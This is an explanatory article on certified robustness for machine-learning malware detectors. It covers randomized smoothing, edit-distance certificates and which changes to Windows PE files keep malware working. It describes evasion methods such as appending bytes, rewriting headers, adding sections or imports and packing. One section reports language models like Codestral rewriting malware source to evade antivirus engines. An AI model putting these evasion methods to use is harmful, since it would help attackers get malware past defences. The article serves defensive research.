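# Certified defences for malware detectors against modified malware that still works

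## What a certificate for a malware detector promises

Malware is software that harms the person who runs it, for instance by encrypting their files for ransom or stealing their passwords. A malware detector classifies files as malicious or benign. Antivirus products long relied on signatures, which are hand-written rules that each match a small family of known threats. New malicious files appear faster than analysts can write rules for them, so developers have added models trained on labelled examples. These models can detect threats no analyst has seen, but an attacker can alter a malicious program so that it still works and the model classifies it as benign. Programs altered this way are called adversarial malware. A certified defence is a detector that comes with a proof, computed for each file, that no alteration within a stated set will change the verdict from malicious to benign.

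Most of this research concerns Windows programs, which come as Portable Executable (PE) files. A PE file starts with headers, which describe the program and give the position of everything else, followed by sections of code and data. Windows reads tables in the file to find, among other things, which library functions the program needs to call.

### Two kinds of static detector

A malware detector can use dynamic analysis, which runs a suspicious program in a closed environment and observes it, or static analysis, which judges the file from its content alone. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, give the usual reasons for avoiding dynamic analysis: it needs a lot of computing, and some malware detects the test environment and does nothing harmful there. Static analysis takes little computing and happens before the program has run, but compression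 or encryption can hide part of a file's content from it.

Raff and colleagues proposed MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a file. Its input length is fixed at 2^21 bytes, or 2 MB, according to *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019). MalConv pads shorter files with zeros at the end and truncates longer ones. A learned table turns each byte into eight numbers. A convolutional layer then applies 128 filters to each consecutive 500-byte block, about 4,200 blocks for a full input. The network keeps only each filter's strongest response across the file, and a small final network turns these maxima into a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 usually means malicious. Newer byte-reading detectors use deeper networks and transformers, as *Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes, but the certified defences for raw bytes mostly build on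 MalConv.

The other standard approach extracts a fixed list of numbers from the file and gives the model only those numbers. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) published the best-known list and a dataset of 1.1 million Windows files. Its extractor parses the file and records its size, its header fields, the functions it imports and exports, and the name, size and entropy (a measure of how random the bytes look) of each section. It also records counts that need no parsing, such as how often each of the 256 byte values occurs. The first version had 2,351 numbers. The second added a group for the header's data directories, bringing the total to 2,381, the figure reported in *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022). *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) introduced a third version with 2,568. The model that uses these numbers is usually a large ensemble of decision trees.

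Comparing such models requires the false positive rate, the share of benign files that a detector wrongly flags. A detector gives each file a score, and its owner picks the threshold for flagging. A lower threshold catches more malware but also flags more benign files. At a rate of 1%, a scan of 100,000 benign files raises 1,000 false alarms, and Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%. With the rate under 0.1%, Anderson and Roth's decision trees detected 92.99% of the malware in their test set, and MalConv detected 92.2%. Anderson and Roth call their dataset relatively easy because more than 40 antivirus vendors had flagged each malicious file in it.

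### An attack with appended bytes

The simplest way to evade a static detector is to add bytes at the end of a file. Windows loads the parts of a program that its headers point to. An ordinary program doesn't use the bytes after those parts, which Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) call the overlay in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, so the altered malware does exactly what it did before. Other changes also leave a program working, including some to its headers and code. MalConv still reads the added bytes if they fall within its 2 MB input, and it has no built-in way to distinguish them from code. In *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018) appended 10,000 bytes, less than 1% of the model's input, to malicious files and got 60% of them past a MalConv network they had trained. They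 acknowledge that the network's small training dataset and its input of only about a million bytes may both have made evasion easier.

The same alteration has a different effect on models that use extracted features. The appended block changes the file size and the share of every byte value but leaves the list of imported functions unchanged.

### Proof against trial

A natural way to test a detector is to attack it and count how often it fails. A good result shows only that the attacks tried did not work. Kolosnjaji and colleagues also appended random bytes, with little effect, and a defender who tried only that attack would have wrongly thought the network safe. Image recognition had the same problem on a larger scale. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) note in *RS-Del* that, months before a 2018 machine-learning conference, attackers had already broken six of the nine defences in its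 accepted papers.

A certificate offers a proof instead. Write f for the detector, x for a file, and N(x) for a set of files around x, the certified region. A certificate for x is a guarantee that

f(x) = f(x′) for every x′ in N(x).

When N(x) is the set of all files within some distance of x, that distance is called the certified radius. Nobody can prove the equation by checking the files one at a time, because there are too many. 128 bytes can take 256^128 different values, roughly 10^308, and Huang and colleagues estimate that a brute-force check at a radius of 128 bytes would need even more queries to the model. A usable method therefore has to reason about all the files in N(x) at once.

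Malware that the detector misses can hold a valid certificate as benign, because the equation does not guarantee that the verdict is right. The equation also does not cover files outside N(x), so the choice of region matters a great deal. It is slightly stricter than a defender needs, because malware authors gain little from making a benign file look malicious. Some methods therefore prove only that a malicious verdict cannot become a benign one.

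A certification method is sound if it never issues a certificate for a region that contains a file with a different verdict from the original. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, distinguish exact methods, which always determine whether the region contains such a file, from conservative ones, which are "sound but incomplete". Conservative methods, which include nearly all those that work on large models, may fail to certify a file even when the region contains no such variant, so a missing certificate does not prove a weakness.

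Researchers usually summarise a certified defence by its certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test files that the detector classifies correctly with a certificate of radius r or more. This figure cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, and it falls as r grows. Huang and colleagues report 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023), whose certificates cover one continuous altered block, reports an ordinary accuracy of 98.18% and a certified accuracy of at most 53.97%. The two methods certify against different kinds of change, so these figures cannot be used to rank them.

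Certified accuracy on malware also means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. A detector that calls every file malicious is useless, yet it has a certificate of unlimited radius for every piece of malware.

### Randomized smoothing

When Cohen and colleagues wrote, no exact certification method had scaled beyond networks of moderate size. Randomized smoothing avoids this limit by treating the network as a black box. An ordinary model, the base classifier, labels many noisy copies of the same input, and the smoothed classifier returns the label with the most votes. The noisy copies of two similar inputs largely overlap, so the vote cannot differ much between them, however erratic the base classifier may be on any single copy. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so the base classifier on its own may remain as easy to fool as before.

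With two classes, the procedure of Cohen and colleagues runs as follows. A first small sample, 100 copies in their experiments, picks the likely winner. A second sample of 100,000 copies measures its vote share. Because even a large sample only estimates the true share, the method computes a lower confidence bound p, a figure that the true share exceeds except with some small probability α, which they set at 0.001. If p is no greater than one half, the method abstains, that is, it gives no verdict. Otherwise it returns the winning class with the radius

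R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If 60,000 of the 100,000 copies vote malicious, p is about 0.595 and the radius only 0.24σ. With 99,000 votes the radius is about 2.3σ. Even a unanimous vote gives no more than about 3.8σ, because a finite sample can never show that the true share is 1.

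The formula comes from a worst-case argument. An attacker moves the input by a vector of length d, and the defender knows only that the base classifier correctly labels at least a share p of the noisy copies around the original point. Of all the classifiers that fit this description, the one that does worst at the new point has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's move. Its vote share there is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which is above one half exactly when d is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p). The real classifier does at least as well, so it also keeps its majority within that radius. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote share alone cannot justify a larger radius.

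All of this requires the noise to be Gaussian, independent across input coordinates, and with the same standard deviation σ on each. Distance then means Euclidean (straight-line) distance. Other kinds of noise need a different proof and give a region of a different shape.

A larger σ gives a larger radius but lowers accuracy, because the noise also obscures the information the classifier relies on. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. For a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%.

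False certificates and abstentions matter more for malware than for photographs. Each file's certificate can be wrong with probability up to α, so a defender who issues a thousand certificates at α = 0.001 should allow for one false one. The ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies per prediction, and on 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an adversary can force abstention by aiming for a nearly even vote. Blocking every file the scanner abstains on would turn abstentions on benign programs into false positives, while letting those files through would allow the attacker to succeed without a benign verdict.

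### Why distances from image recognition do not fit programs

Straight-line distance suits images because pixel values are quantities. A brightness of 117 looks almost the same as 116, and a person sees the same thing in a picture when every pixel is close to the original.

Bytes are symbols, and two bytes with adjacent values can have opposite effects. In the machine code of ordinary PCs, for example, 116 can mean "jump if equal" and 117 "jump if not equal". Raff and colleagues gave MalConv its learned table to avoid implying that some byte values are closer together than others. Adding Gaussian noise to a byte produces fractional values, which no byte in a file can take. One could instead add the noise to the eight numbers that the table assigns to each byte, but these are numbers that training happened to produce, and it would be hard to say what a radius measured in them means for a file.

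Straight-line distance also requires two inputs with the same number of coordinates, but programs vary in size. Padding every program to 2 MB makes the lengths equal, but inserting one byte near the start still shifts all later bytes by one place, so a position-by-position count finds differences almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore use edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Under this measure, the inserted byte counts as one edit.

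Extracted features look more promising, since they are numeric and every file has the same number of them, but their scales differ widely. The sample record that Anderson and Roth print has a file size of 33,334 bytes, while the share of any byte value lies between 0 and 1, so noise large enough to blur the file size would obliterate the byte shares. Rescaling helps with that, but it does not turn a ball around the feature vector into a set of files, because the features change together. An appended block, for example, shifts both the file size and the byte shares, and many points in the ball belong to no program.

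Saha and colleagues note that changing even one random byte may alter what a program does or stop it from running, so a small ball of files around a piece of malware consists largely of harmless files. A proof can include them, since a verdict that holds for the whole ball also holds for the working malware in it, but part of the guarantee then covers files that pose no threat.

The last and most damaging mismatch with the image model is in how large a change the attacker can make. An attacker who alters a picture must keep the change small, or a person will notice. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) observe that victims never look at malware's bytes, so a large change serves the attacker nearly as well as a small one, provided the program still works. Kolosnjaji and colleagues appended 10,000 bytes, about 78 times the 128-byte radius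 at which Huang and colleagues report 91%, and Gibert and colleagues say that current attacks usually change thousands of bytes. Gimenez and colleagues conclude that a defence should limit the kinds of transformation an attacker can use, but not their size.

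## Which changes leave a program working

If attackers are limited by the kind of change they can make rather than its size, a defender has to know which changes leave malware working. Researchers have catalogued many of these changes, but nobody can list them all.

### Why the working variants have no exact description

No algorithm can sort all files into working variants of a particular piece of malware and everything else. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program does, and that some programs have and others lack. It states that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has that property. Behaving like a particular piece of malware is such a property.

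No general procedure can determine whether a malicious program still works after it has been altered, even when the alteration is simple. Suppose a variant of a malicious program M first runs an unrelated program Q, which only computes something, and then runs M. The variant does everything M does, after a delay, if Q eventually stops, but it never reaches M and so does no harm if Q runs forever. A procedure that could always determine whether such a variant still works could therefore also determine whether any given Q stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

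The theorem rules out a procedure that answers correctly for every program, but it does not rule out proofs about particular changes. For example, if a program never reads its own file, bytes that Windows never loads cannot affect it. A tool can also restrict itself to changes that its author has shown to be harmless, though it will miss others that would work too. In *Tarallo*, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) call it impossible to prove formally that a modified program behaves exactly like the original, because the question comes down to whether a program halts. That is right for a method meant to cover every program, but too strong as a claim about any single program. A real computer has finite memory, so an exhaustive search could in principle settle the question, but it would take hopelessly long.

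In general, then, a defender cannot make the certified region match the set of working variants exactly. Working variants left out of the region might evade detection, so it is safer to include some variants that don't work than to leave out some that do.

Modified malware also doesn't have to behave identically to be useful to an attacker. Ransomware that encrypts the same files in a different order, or waits ten minutes before it starts, still lets its owner demand a ransom. A password stealer that can no longer take screenshots may still be worth sending out. Researchers differ on which changes they allow an attacker to make. Digregorio and colleagues allow only adding calls to Windows functions (API calls), arguing that deleting or changing an existing call would damage the program. Gimenez and colleagues also consider an attacker who replaces one call with an equivalent one.

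A modified program may also run without error but no longer do the harm its author intended. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) separates three properties: whether a file has a valid format, whether it runs, and whether it still does harm. A file can keep a valid format and still fail to run.

### What an attack on real files has to satisfy

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) turned these considerations into a definition in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They distinguish the problem space, which contains actual files, from the feature space, which contains the numbers a model takes as input. An attacker starts with a file z and applies a sequence of changes T to obtain the file T(z), which counts as a real attack if it meets four conditions.

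The attacker must build T from available transformations, meaning changes that software can apply automatically. In some settings, these can only add material. T must also preserve the semantics of the original program. Because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, Pierazzi and colleagues count z and T(z) as equivalent if they give the same result on every test in a suite. "Still works" therefore always means "passes these tests", and a weak suite makes an attack look more successful than it is.

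The third condition, plausibility, requires that T(z) look genuine to a person who examines it, and checking this usually takes human judgement. The last condition, robustness to preprocessing, requires that the attacker's changes survive if the defender cleans files before classifying them, for instance by removing code that never runs. In symbols, A(T(z)) = T(z) for every cleaning step A that the attacker expects.

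For Windows malware, the last two conditions restrict attackers less than the others, since victims never inspect the bytes and many detectors do no cleaning, but defenders can still use them. Kolosnjaji and colleagues acknowledge that a simple check of the headers or the section table can reveal appended bytes. Editing tools also leave traces. The experiments in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the attack tool gym-malware, used LIEF, an editing library that marks every file it rewrites. A detector retrained on such files may learn to recognise LIEF's marks instead of malware, which would make it look more robust than it is.

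Pierazzi and colleagues tested their definition with an attack on Android apps. Their program takes a working piece of code from a benign app, together with the statements that prepare its inputs, and inserts it into a malicious app. The program only adds code, so the malicious part stays unchanged. Producing one evasive app took a few minutes on average.

Transplants of this kind rarely change only what the attacker wanted to change. Suppose that the original file has the feature vector x and that adding δ to it would fool the model. To get δ, the attacker inserts a call to some function, but the call needs valid parameters and the function's library, and these alter other features as well. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unplanned part side-effect features and write it η, so that the altered file has the features

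φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where φ is the feature map, the procedure that turns a file into numbers. The side effects can move the score in either direction. An attacker generally cannot compute them in advance, and the same inserted code can produce different ones in two different programs. On Windows, for example, a tool that adds one imported function may also have to add a section, which disturbs the same features as an appended block.

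They also prove that an evasive file can exist only if the constraints permit an evasive feature vector. A defender who proves that no permitted vector evades detection has therefore shown that no modified file can, provided that the permitted set allows for the side effects of modifying a file. An evasive vector guarantees an evasive file only if the attacker can produce any permitted change of features exactly, which is usually impossible for programs because some vectors match no file.

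### The changes, from header fields to the whole file

A Windows program begins with a 64-byte header left over from MS-DOS, followed by a small program (the stub) that does nothing on a modern system. The PE headers come next, then a table with a 40-byte entry for each section, and then the sections themselves. Each section starts at a multiple of the file alignment, usually 512 bytes, and zeros fill any space between one section and the next.

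The table below lists the main families of change. Its last column is based on *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (Kozák, Jureček and colleagues, 2023), which applied single changes to 100 benign programs with four attack tools and counted how many programs still worked. Where several tools offered the same change, the column gives the worst and best results.

| Change | Effect on the bytes | Typical size | Still working, of 100 |
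|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the DOS header | overwrites | up to 58 bytes, more with the stub | not tested |
| Changing the checksum or a section's name | overwrites | 4 or 8 bytes | 89 to 100 |
| Filling spare space in a section | overwrites | under 512 bytes per section | 8 to 99 |
| Enlarging the DOS header or moving the sections back | inserts, and shifts what follows | usually multiples of 512 bytes | not tested |
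| Appending data | inserts at the end | no fixed limit, often thousands of bytes | 99 to 100 |
| Adding a section | inserts, and shifts any appended data | a 40-byte entry plus multiples of 512 bytes | 4 to 98 |
| Adding an import | inserts, and overwrites an 8-byte pointer | a new section | 20 to 66 |
| Removing the digital signature | deletes, usually at the end | usually several thousand bytes | 22 to 91 |
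| Replacing instructions with equivalents | overwrites | a few bytes in each of many places | not tested |
| Moving instructions to another place | overwrites and inserts | a jump of about 5 bytes, plus the moved code | not tested |
| Packing | replaces | most of the file | 73 |
| Recompiling altered source code | replaces | up to the whole file | not tested |

Programs still work after changes to the DOS header because Windows reads very little of it. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) explains that the Windows loader checks the two-byte mark at the start, reads the position of the PE header and jumps there. An attacker can change all the other bytes in the DOS header, and Kozák and colleagues cite an attack that evaded MalConv more than 86% of the time by rewriting this header alone. Fields such as the creation date and the section names are mostly labels. Windows verifies the checksum of drivers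 and some libraries, but ordinary programs run even with an incorrect checksum.

An attacker can use the same position field to make space near the front of the file. A larger value makes Windows look for the PE header later in the file and leaves the bytes in between unused. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) describes a similar change to the section table, which makes Windows read each section from a later position in the file. This does not affect the code, because each section still loads at the same address in memory. The inserted block must preserve the file alignment, as *secml-malware* (2021), a software library of such attacks, notes.

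Appending data leaves a program working because Windows does not load the data. Windows does load a new section, but no instruction in the original program refers to it. Adding the section's entry requires at least 40 free bytes after the existing section table, which not every file has. Imports are harder to add. The tool of Kozák and colleagues copies the import table into a new section, adds a library to the copy and points the header to the copy. Even with the best tool, a third of the programs stopped working after an import was added.

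The changes described so far do not alter the original instructions. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) distinguishes them from behavioural changes, which alter what the program executes but keep its intended function. An attacker can replace an instruction with another that has the same effect, or move a run of instructions elsewhere and leave a jump in its place. The *Tarallo* tool of Digregorio and colleagues redirects selected API calls to a new section, where inserted code makes some harmless calls before the original one. The inserted code saves the processor's registers before the harmless calls and restores them afterwards, so that the original call runs with the same register values. Against one detector that classifies programs by their behaviour, the method needed 27 extra calls on average.

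Packing changes more of a program than any other method that doesn't require source code. A packer compresses the program and adds a small routine that unpacks it in memory when it starts. This changes almost every byte of code on disk, but the instructions that finally run stay the same. Kolosnjaji and colleagues consider packing unsuitable for fine adjustments, but an attacker who wants to hide features from a static detector may not need them.

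Edit distance can measure all of these changes, as Huang and colleagues note, but the distance is often large. Kozák and colleagues trained three automated attackers to chain up to 20 or 50 changes, and the altered files grew by 3.1% to 4.6% on average, or 31,000 to 46,000 bytes for a program of one million bytes. When Huang and colleagues ran six published attacks without limiting the number of edits, four produced files well outside the distance their method can certify.

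Changes also differ in who can make them. Ready-made tools can add sections to any program, but Gimenez and colleagues point out that removing an import requires the source code, which criminals who rent their malware may not have.

### How researchers check that a sample still works

The check that takes the least effort is to parse the altered file and confirm that its format is valid. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that 87% to 96% of samples passed its checks of this kind, and concludes from this that successful attacks keep an executable structure. However, a file can pass such checks and still crash at its first instruction. One of the paper's four checks is whether entropy lies within bounds, which has little to do with whether a program runs.

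For many attacks, the researcher instead argues from the documentation that a change is harmless and then trusts the tool that makes it. Kozák and colleagues list eleven earlier attacks and mark seven as having no empirical check of functionality. The gym-malware experiment is among the seven, although its researchers did run ten randomly chosen evasive samples in a virtual machine, and two failed. They attribute the failures to real programs breaking the rules on which such arguments depend. The widely used program PuTTY keeps instructions inside its import table, so rebuilding the table damages its code. Some malware deliberately violates the file format in ways that Windows tolerates but editing tools do not.

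The table above suggests that whether a program still works often depends more on the tool than on the type of change. After gym-malware added a section, 4 of 100 programs still worked, compared with 98 of 100 for the tool that Kozák and colleagues wrote. A defender who saw only the gym-malware result might make the serious mistake of leaving added sections out of the threat model.

Those counts come from single changes, but attacks chain many, and a program that survives each change alone may not survive them all together. If each of 50 changes independently left 99% of programs working, only about 61% would still work after all 50. The true figure may be higher, since a program that tolerates a change once will probably tolerate it again.

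Running a modified program gives better evidence of whether it still works. One way to do this is with an emulator, software that imitates the processor and the Windows functions a program calls. Emulated runs are easy to repeat, but no emulator covers all of Windows, so a working program may stop when it calls a function the emulator lacks. Malware may also do nothing if it detects the emulator.

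A sandbox, which is a monitored machine running real Windows, avoids the problem of missing functions. Researchers run the original and altered files in it and compare the records. *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (2017) required each altered file to make the same API calls as the original, in the same order and with the same return values, apart from calls the attack had added. All 18,000 altered samples met this requirement. The attack also produced a version of the ransomware WannaCry that still encrypted files but was classified as benign by one classifier.

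Such comparisons go wrong when a program behaves differently from one run to the next, as malware can because of timing, the state of the network or deliberate randomness. Digregorio and colleagues therefore ran each sample five times before and five times after alteration. They took the calls that appeared in every original run (leaving out empty ones) and checked whether each one appeared in at least one altered run. By this test, 89% of the samples kept their behaviour. They call this a lower bound, because some of the failures may come from chance differences between runs. But the test can also err in the attacker's favour. If a harmful action occurred in only four of the five original runs, it is left out of the comparison and its loss would go unnoticed.

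Kozák and colleagues dealt with this problem by testing benign programs, which have no reason to behave differently in a sandbox. They ran each program three times before the change and three times after, and compared API calls, processes started and general patterns of activity. A feature matched if it agreed by at least 95% with one of the original runs, and a program passed if two of the three features matched. Their printed pseudocode is more lenient, because it adds up matches over all three altered runs and so requires only two matches out of nine. If their software works the same way, the counts in the table are somewhat too high. Malware may also keep working after editing less often than benign programs do, since it more often departs from the rules of the file format.

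A sandbox can't show whether a change broke malware that does nothing there, and such malware is often most of a collection. *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (2020) first discarded its nonfunctional samples, which were more than 90% of the original dataset. It then compared behaviour reports from the scanning service VirusTotal and found that all 6,037 of its samples still worked after bytes were appended. Discarding the nonfunctional samples was right, because a file that does nothing before or after the change would produce matching reports, but the result therefore covers only the small part of the collection that ran.

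### Rewriting malware with language models

An attacker who has the source code can change a program more thoroughly than any editing tool can, and language models now do some of the rewriting. The survey *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025) describes an early experiment in which researchers used GPT-3.5-Turbo to rewrite four types of malware into 400 variants, then tested 160 of them on six antivirus products. Detection varied considerably by malware type, and ransomware was easier to catch by its behaviour.

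*LLMalMorph* (2025) gives a much fuller account. Its researchers collected the source code of ten Windows malware programs, from 230 to about 8,000 lines long, and used Codestral, an open model with 22 billion parameters, to rewrite them. The model could not reliably handle whole programs, so their software extracted one function at a time, with the declarations it depends on, and asked the model for one of six kinds of rewriting, such as optimising the code, replacing its encryption library or substituting other Windows calls. The rewritten function replaced the original, and a researcher compiled the program, fixing errors by hand where necessary. The fixes took 13.67 hours for 618 variants, or about 1.3 minutes each. The variants are not independent, because each contains the functions rewritten before it.

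On VirusTotal, which runs a file through dozens of antivirus engines, 449 of the 618 variants triggered fewer detections than the original. The average share of engines that flagged the simplest program fell from 72% to 41%. For three of the more complex programs, it fell by 10 to 15 percentage points.

To test whether the variants still worked, the researchers recorded API calls in a sandbox and measured how much of the original sequence survived in order. A variant passed if at least 96% did. Among variants with fewer VirusTotal detections, the share that passed ranged from 20% for the ransomware Conti to 86% for the ransomware RedPetya, and was below 42% for five of the ten programs. The unweighted average over the ten was about 52%. Some variants that failed may still have worked, because the researchers found that most variants with their key behaviour intact scored 96% or lower. Replacing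 Windows calls with equivalents, as the prompt requested, can itself lower the score.

The results against machine-learning detectors are less informative than the headline figure of 91% suggests. With thresholds set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, MalConv and one other model missed all ten original programs, so evasion could not be tested on them. A third detector, Malgraph, detected four. The 91% is the share of variants of one program, the ransomware Babuk, that got past Malgraph after one kind of rewriting, whether or not they still worked. In the separate VirusTotal comparison, only 30% of Babuk's less-detected variants passed the functionality check.

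A low pass rate should not reassure defenders much, however, because an attacker can run each variant, throw away the broken ones and send out the rest. Coding models have also improved greatly since Codestral came out in 2024, so the share of broken variants and the time spent on repairs would probably both be lower today.

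## Stating the attacker's options so that a proof can cover them

No algorithm can pick out exactly the working variants of a program, so a certificate has to cover some other set of files that a defender can define and use in a proof. The certificate's protection depends on how that set overlaps with the variants an attacker can produce.

### The attacker's set and the certified set

Write A(x) for the working variants of a malicious file x that the attacker can reach, and N(x) for the certified region, as before. A certificate for x guarantees that the detector catches every file that belongs to both sets. A working variant outside N(x) may evade detection even though the certificate is perfectly valid. To protect against everything the attacker can do, the region must contain all of A(x):

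A(x) ⊆ N(x).

The region N(x) will usually contain many other files, most of them broken, but they do not weaken the guarantee. Huang and colleagues think that overestimating the attacker in this way is probably unavoidable, since functionally equivalent files are hard even to specify, and they point out that it only makes the certificate stronger than it needs to be. A defender therefore never has to run the files in the region or check what they do. Sandbox tests are still useful for finding out which kinds of change leave programs working and so belong in the region.

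Broken files make certificates harder to obtain. A certifier cannot issue a certificate if the detector would classify even one file in N(x) as benign, and that file may be a program that crashes as soon as it starts. The certificate is then less tight, so it understates how well the detector resists real attackers. Huang and colleagues warn that this applies to their own certificates.

Harmless programs that do work are a more serious problem. Huang and colleagues give an example from language, where "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" differ by one word. If a sentiment classifier has a certified radius of one word around the first sentence, it must get one of the two wrong. Similarly, suppose an attacker inserts 100 bytes of harmful code into a legitimate program. A detector certified to flag every file within 128 edits of the infected one must also flag the clean original, since it lies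 within that range.

### A 100-byte program

Suppose a malicious program is 100 bytes long and the loader ignores 20 of them. An attacker who may rewrite only those 20 bytes can produce 256^20 variants, or about 1.5 × 10^48. A defender who knows which bytes the loader ignores can use exactly this set of variants as N(x).

A defender who doesn't know which 20 bytes the attacker can change might certify all files that differ from the original in at most 20 positions. There are C(100,20) × 255^20 files that differ in exactly 20 positions, where C(100,20) is the number of ways to choose 20 positions out of 100. That is about 5 × 10^20 times as many as the attacker can produce, and files with fewer differences add only another 0.1%. Nearly all of these files differ from the original in at least one of the 80 bytes that the program needs.

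Now suppose the detector flags any file that contains a certain four-byte sequence, and in this program the sequence lies among the 80 bytes. The attacker cannot evade this detector, and a certificate for the exact region would confirm that. For the wider region, the certifier cannot certify even a one-byte radius, because changing one byte of the sequence makes the detector classify the file as benign. The changed program might crash, but the certifier cannot account for that.

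Reducing the radius to obtain a certificate creates the opposite problem, because the certificate then leaves out variants the attacker can still use. If the attacker can fill 20 bytes, a radius of 19 covers only about 7.5% of the variants, since most ways of filling those bytes change all 20.

### Distances, lists and features

Researchers define N(x) in three main ways: as a distance between files, a closed list of transformations, or a region of feature space. The table divides the distances further, where r is the certified radius.

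| Region | Wrongly includes | Wrongly leaves out | Who keeps it up to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altered block of limited length | broken files | changes in separate places, longer blocks | the defender, by revising the length |
| Substitutions in up to r positions | broken files | most insertions and deletions | the defender, by revising r |
| Up to r edits of any kind | broken files, harmless programs nearby | all larger changes | the defender, by revising r |
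| Listed transformations, applied any number of times | variants that a tool broke, variants too large to use | every transformation not on the list | an analyst who follows new attacks |
| A region of feature space | feature vectors that no file has | files whose features move further than expected | whoever maintains the feature map and knows the attacks |

A distance is simple to state and does not depend on how Windows loads a program, so it needs little maintenance. However, it does not reflect which bytes matter. In the 100-byte example, if the 20 ignored bytes are side by side, the region "one altered block of 20 bytes" fits quite well. The block can start at 81 positions, so the region contains at most 81 times as many files as the attacker can produce. If the ignored bytes are in two groups of ten at opposite ends of the program, the same region misses almost every variant.

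Real attacks often change several places in a file at once, for example when they add a section. Huang and colleagues object to the one-block model because few evasion researchers assume it and many published attacks don't fit it. Counting substitutions covers scattered overwriting, but only edit distance also covers insertions and deletions.

A defender can also restrict which edits count, for instance by assuming that the attacker inserts bytes but never deletes them. *AdaptDel* (2025), which certifies text classifiers, notes that the distance then depends on direction. One insertion may turn x into x′, but no permitted edit can turn x′ back into x, so the defender must measure from the original malware to the variant.

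A certificate can cover a huge number of files and still miss an easy attack. Huang and colleagues calculate that a radius of 128 bytes around a 10 KB file covers more than 10^606 files. An attacker who appends 129 bytes produces a file outside that set.

A closed list of transformations has no such limit. Gimenez and colleagues let the attacker apply the listed transformations as often as they like, so a list that includes appending data covers appending 129 bytes or 129 million. But the proof does not cover a transformation missing from the list, however small the change. If the list contains only additions, it does not cover replacing one Windows call with an equivalent, because that lowers the count of the original call. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, similarly criticise earlier malware detectors for guarantees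 that hold only against attackers who add features.

Gimenez and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on someone updating the risk analysis as attackers gain new abilities. If an attacker invents a new transformation, the theorem remains true but does not cover that attacker. Proving robustness against an arbitrary list of transformations is also hard. Huang and colleagues mention a method for text-rewriting rules, but it works only for small sets of rules and one type of neural network. Gimenez and colleagues avoid this difficulty by designing the detector around the list.

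A region of feature space covers the attacker's options if it contains φ(x′) for every working variant x′. Pierazzi and colleagues describe a common form, which sets a lower and an upper limit on how much each feature can change. A lower limit of zero means the attacker can't reduce that feature. Many files share the same feature vector, which can help the defender. For example, a detector that reads only the list of imported functions needs no allowance for appended data, however long.

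The defender still has to show that real changes to files stay within the region. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) leave out this step. Their detector represents each file as a vector of the 2,381 EMBER features and classifies 50 altered copies of that vector. Each copy has a fifth of the feature groups set to zero and Gaussian noise added to a tenth of the remaining features. They calculate the radius with the formula of Cohen and colleagues. In their worked example, σ is 0.3, the detector classifies 90 of 100 copies as malicious, and the radius is about 0.23. They present such radii as protection against metamorphic malware, which rewrites its own instructions into equivalent ones, but they do not show that rewriting moves the features by less than the radius. Their description of the method does not mention rescaling the features. Without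 rescaling, appending a single byte raises the file-size feature by 1, which takes the file outside a radius of 0.23.

The formula is also invalid for this kind of noise, because it requires noise on every feature. A counterexample is a base classifier that looks at one feature and votes malicious when its value is below some positive threshold. The feature is unchanged in 72% of copies, receives noise in 8% and becomes zero in 20%. For a file whose value is just under the threshold, about 96% of copies therefore vote malicious, and the formula gives a radius of about 0.5. But a tiny increase that takes the value over the threshold reduces the malicious vote to about 24%.

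Their experiment does not make up for the missing proof, because the attack hardly tested the defence. After a metamorphic tool rewrote the test malware, the unprotected classifier still caught 99.80% of it, and the smoothed one caught 99.86%.

Limits on features can also come from observing attackers. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) takes its properties from expert knowledge and measurement studies, and trains classifiers that provably satisfy them. It tests the classifiers on Twitter spam and cryptojacking, the secret use of other people's computers to produce cryptocurrency. Such limits need rechecking whenever attackers change their methods. For Windows malware, they also need rechecking whenever the feature map changes, as EMBER's has twice.

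### Edit distance as a measure of the attacker's cost

Huang and colleagues defend edit distance as "a reasonable proxy" for the effort an attack takes. Many attacks make small local changes one after another until the file gets past the detector. The distance from the original grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so an attacker who wants to save steps also has a reason to keep the distance small.

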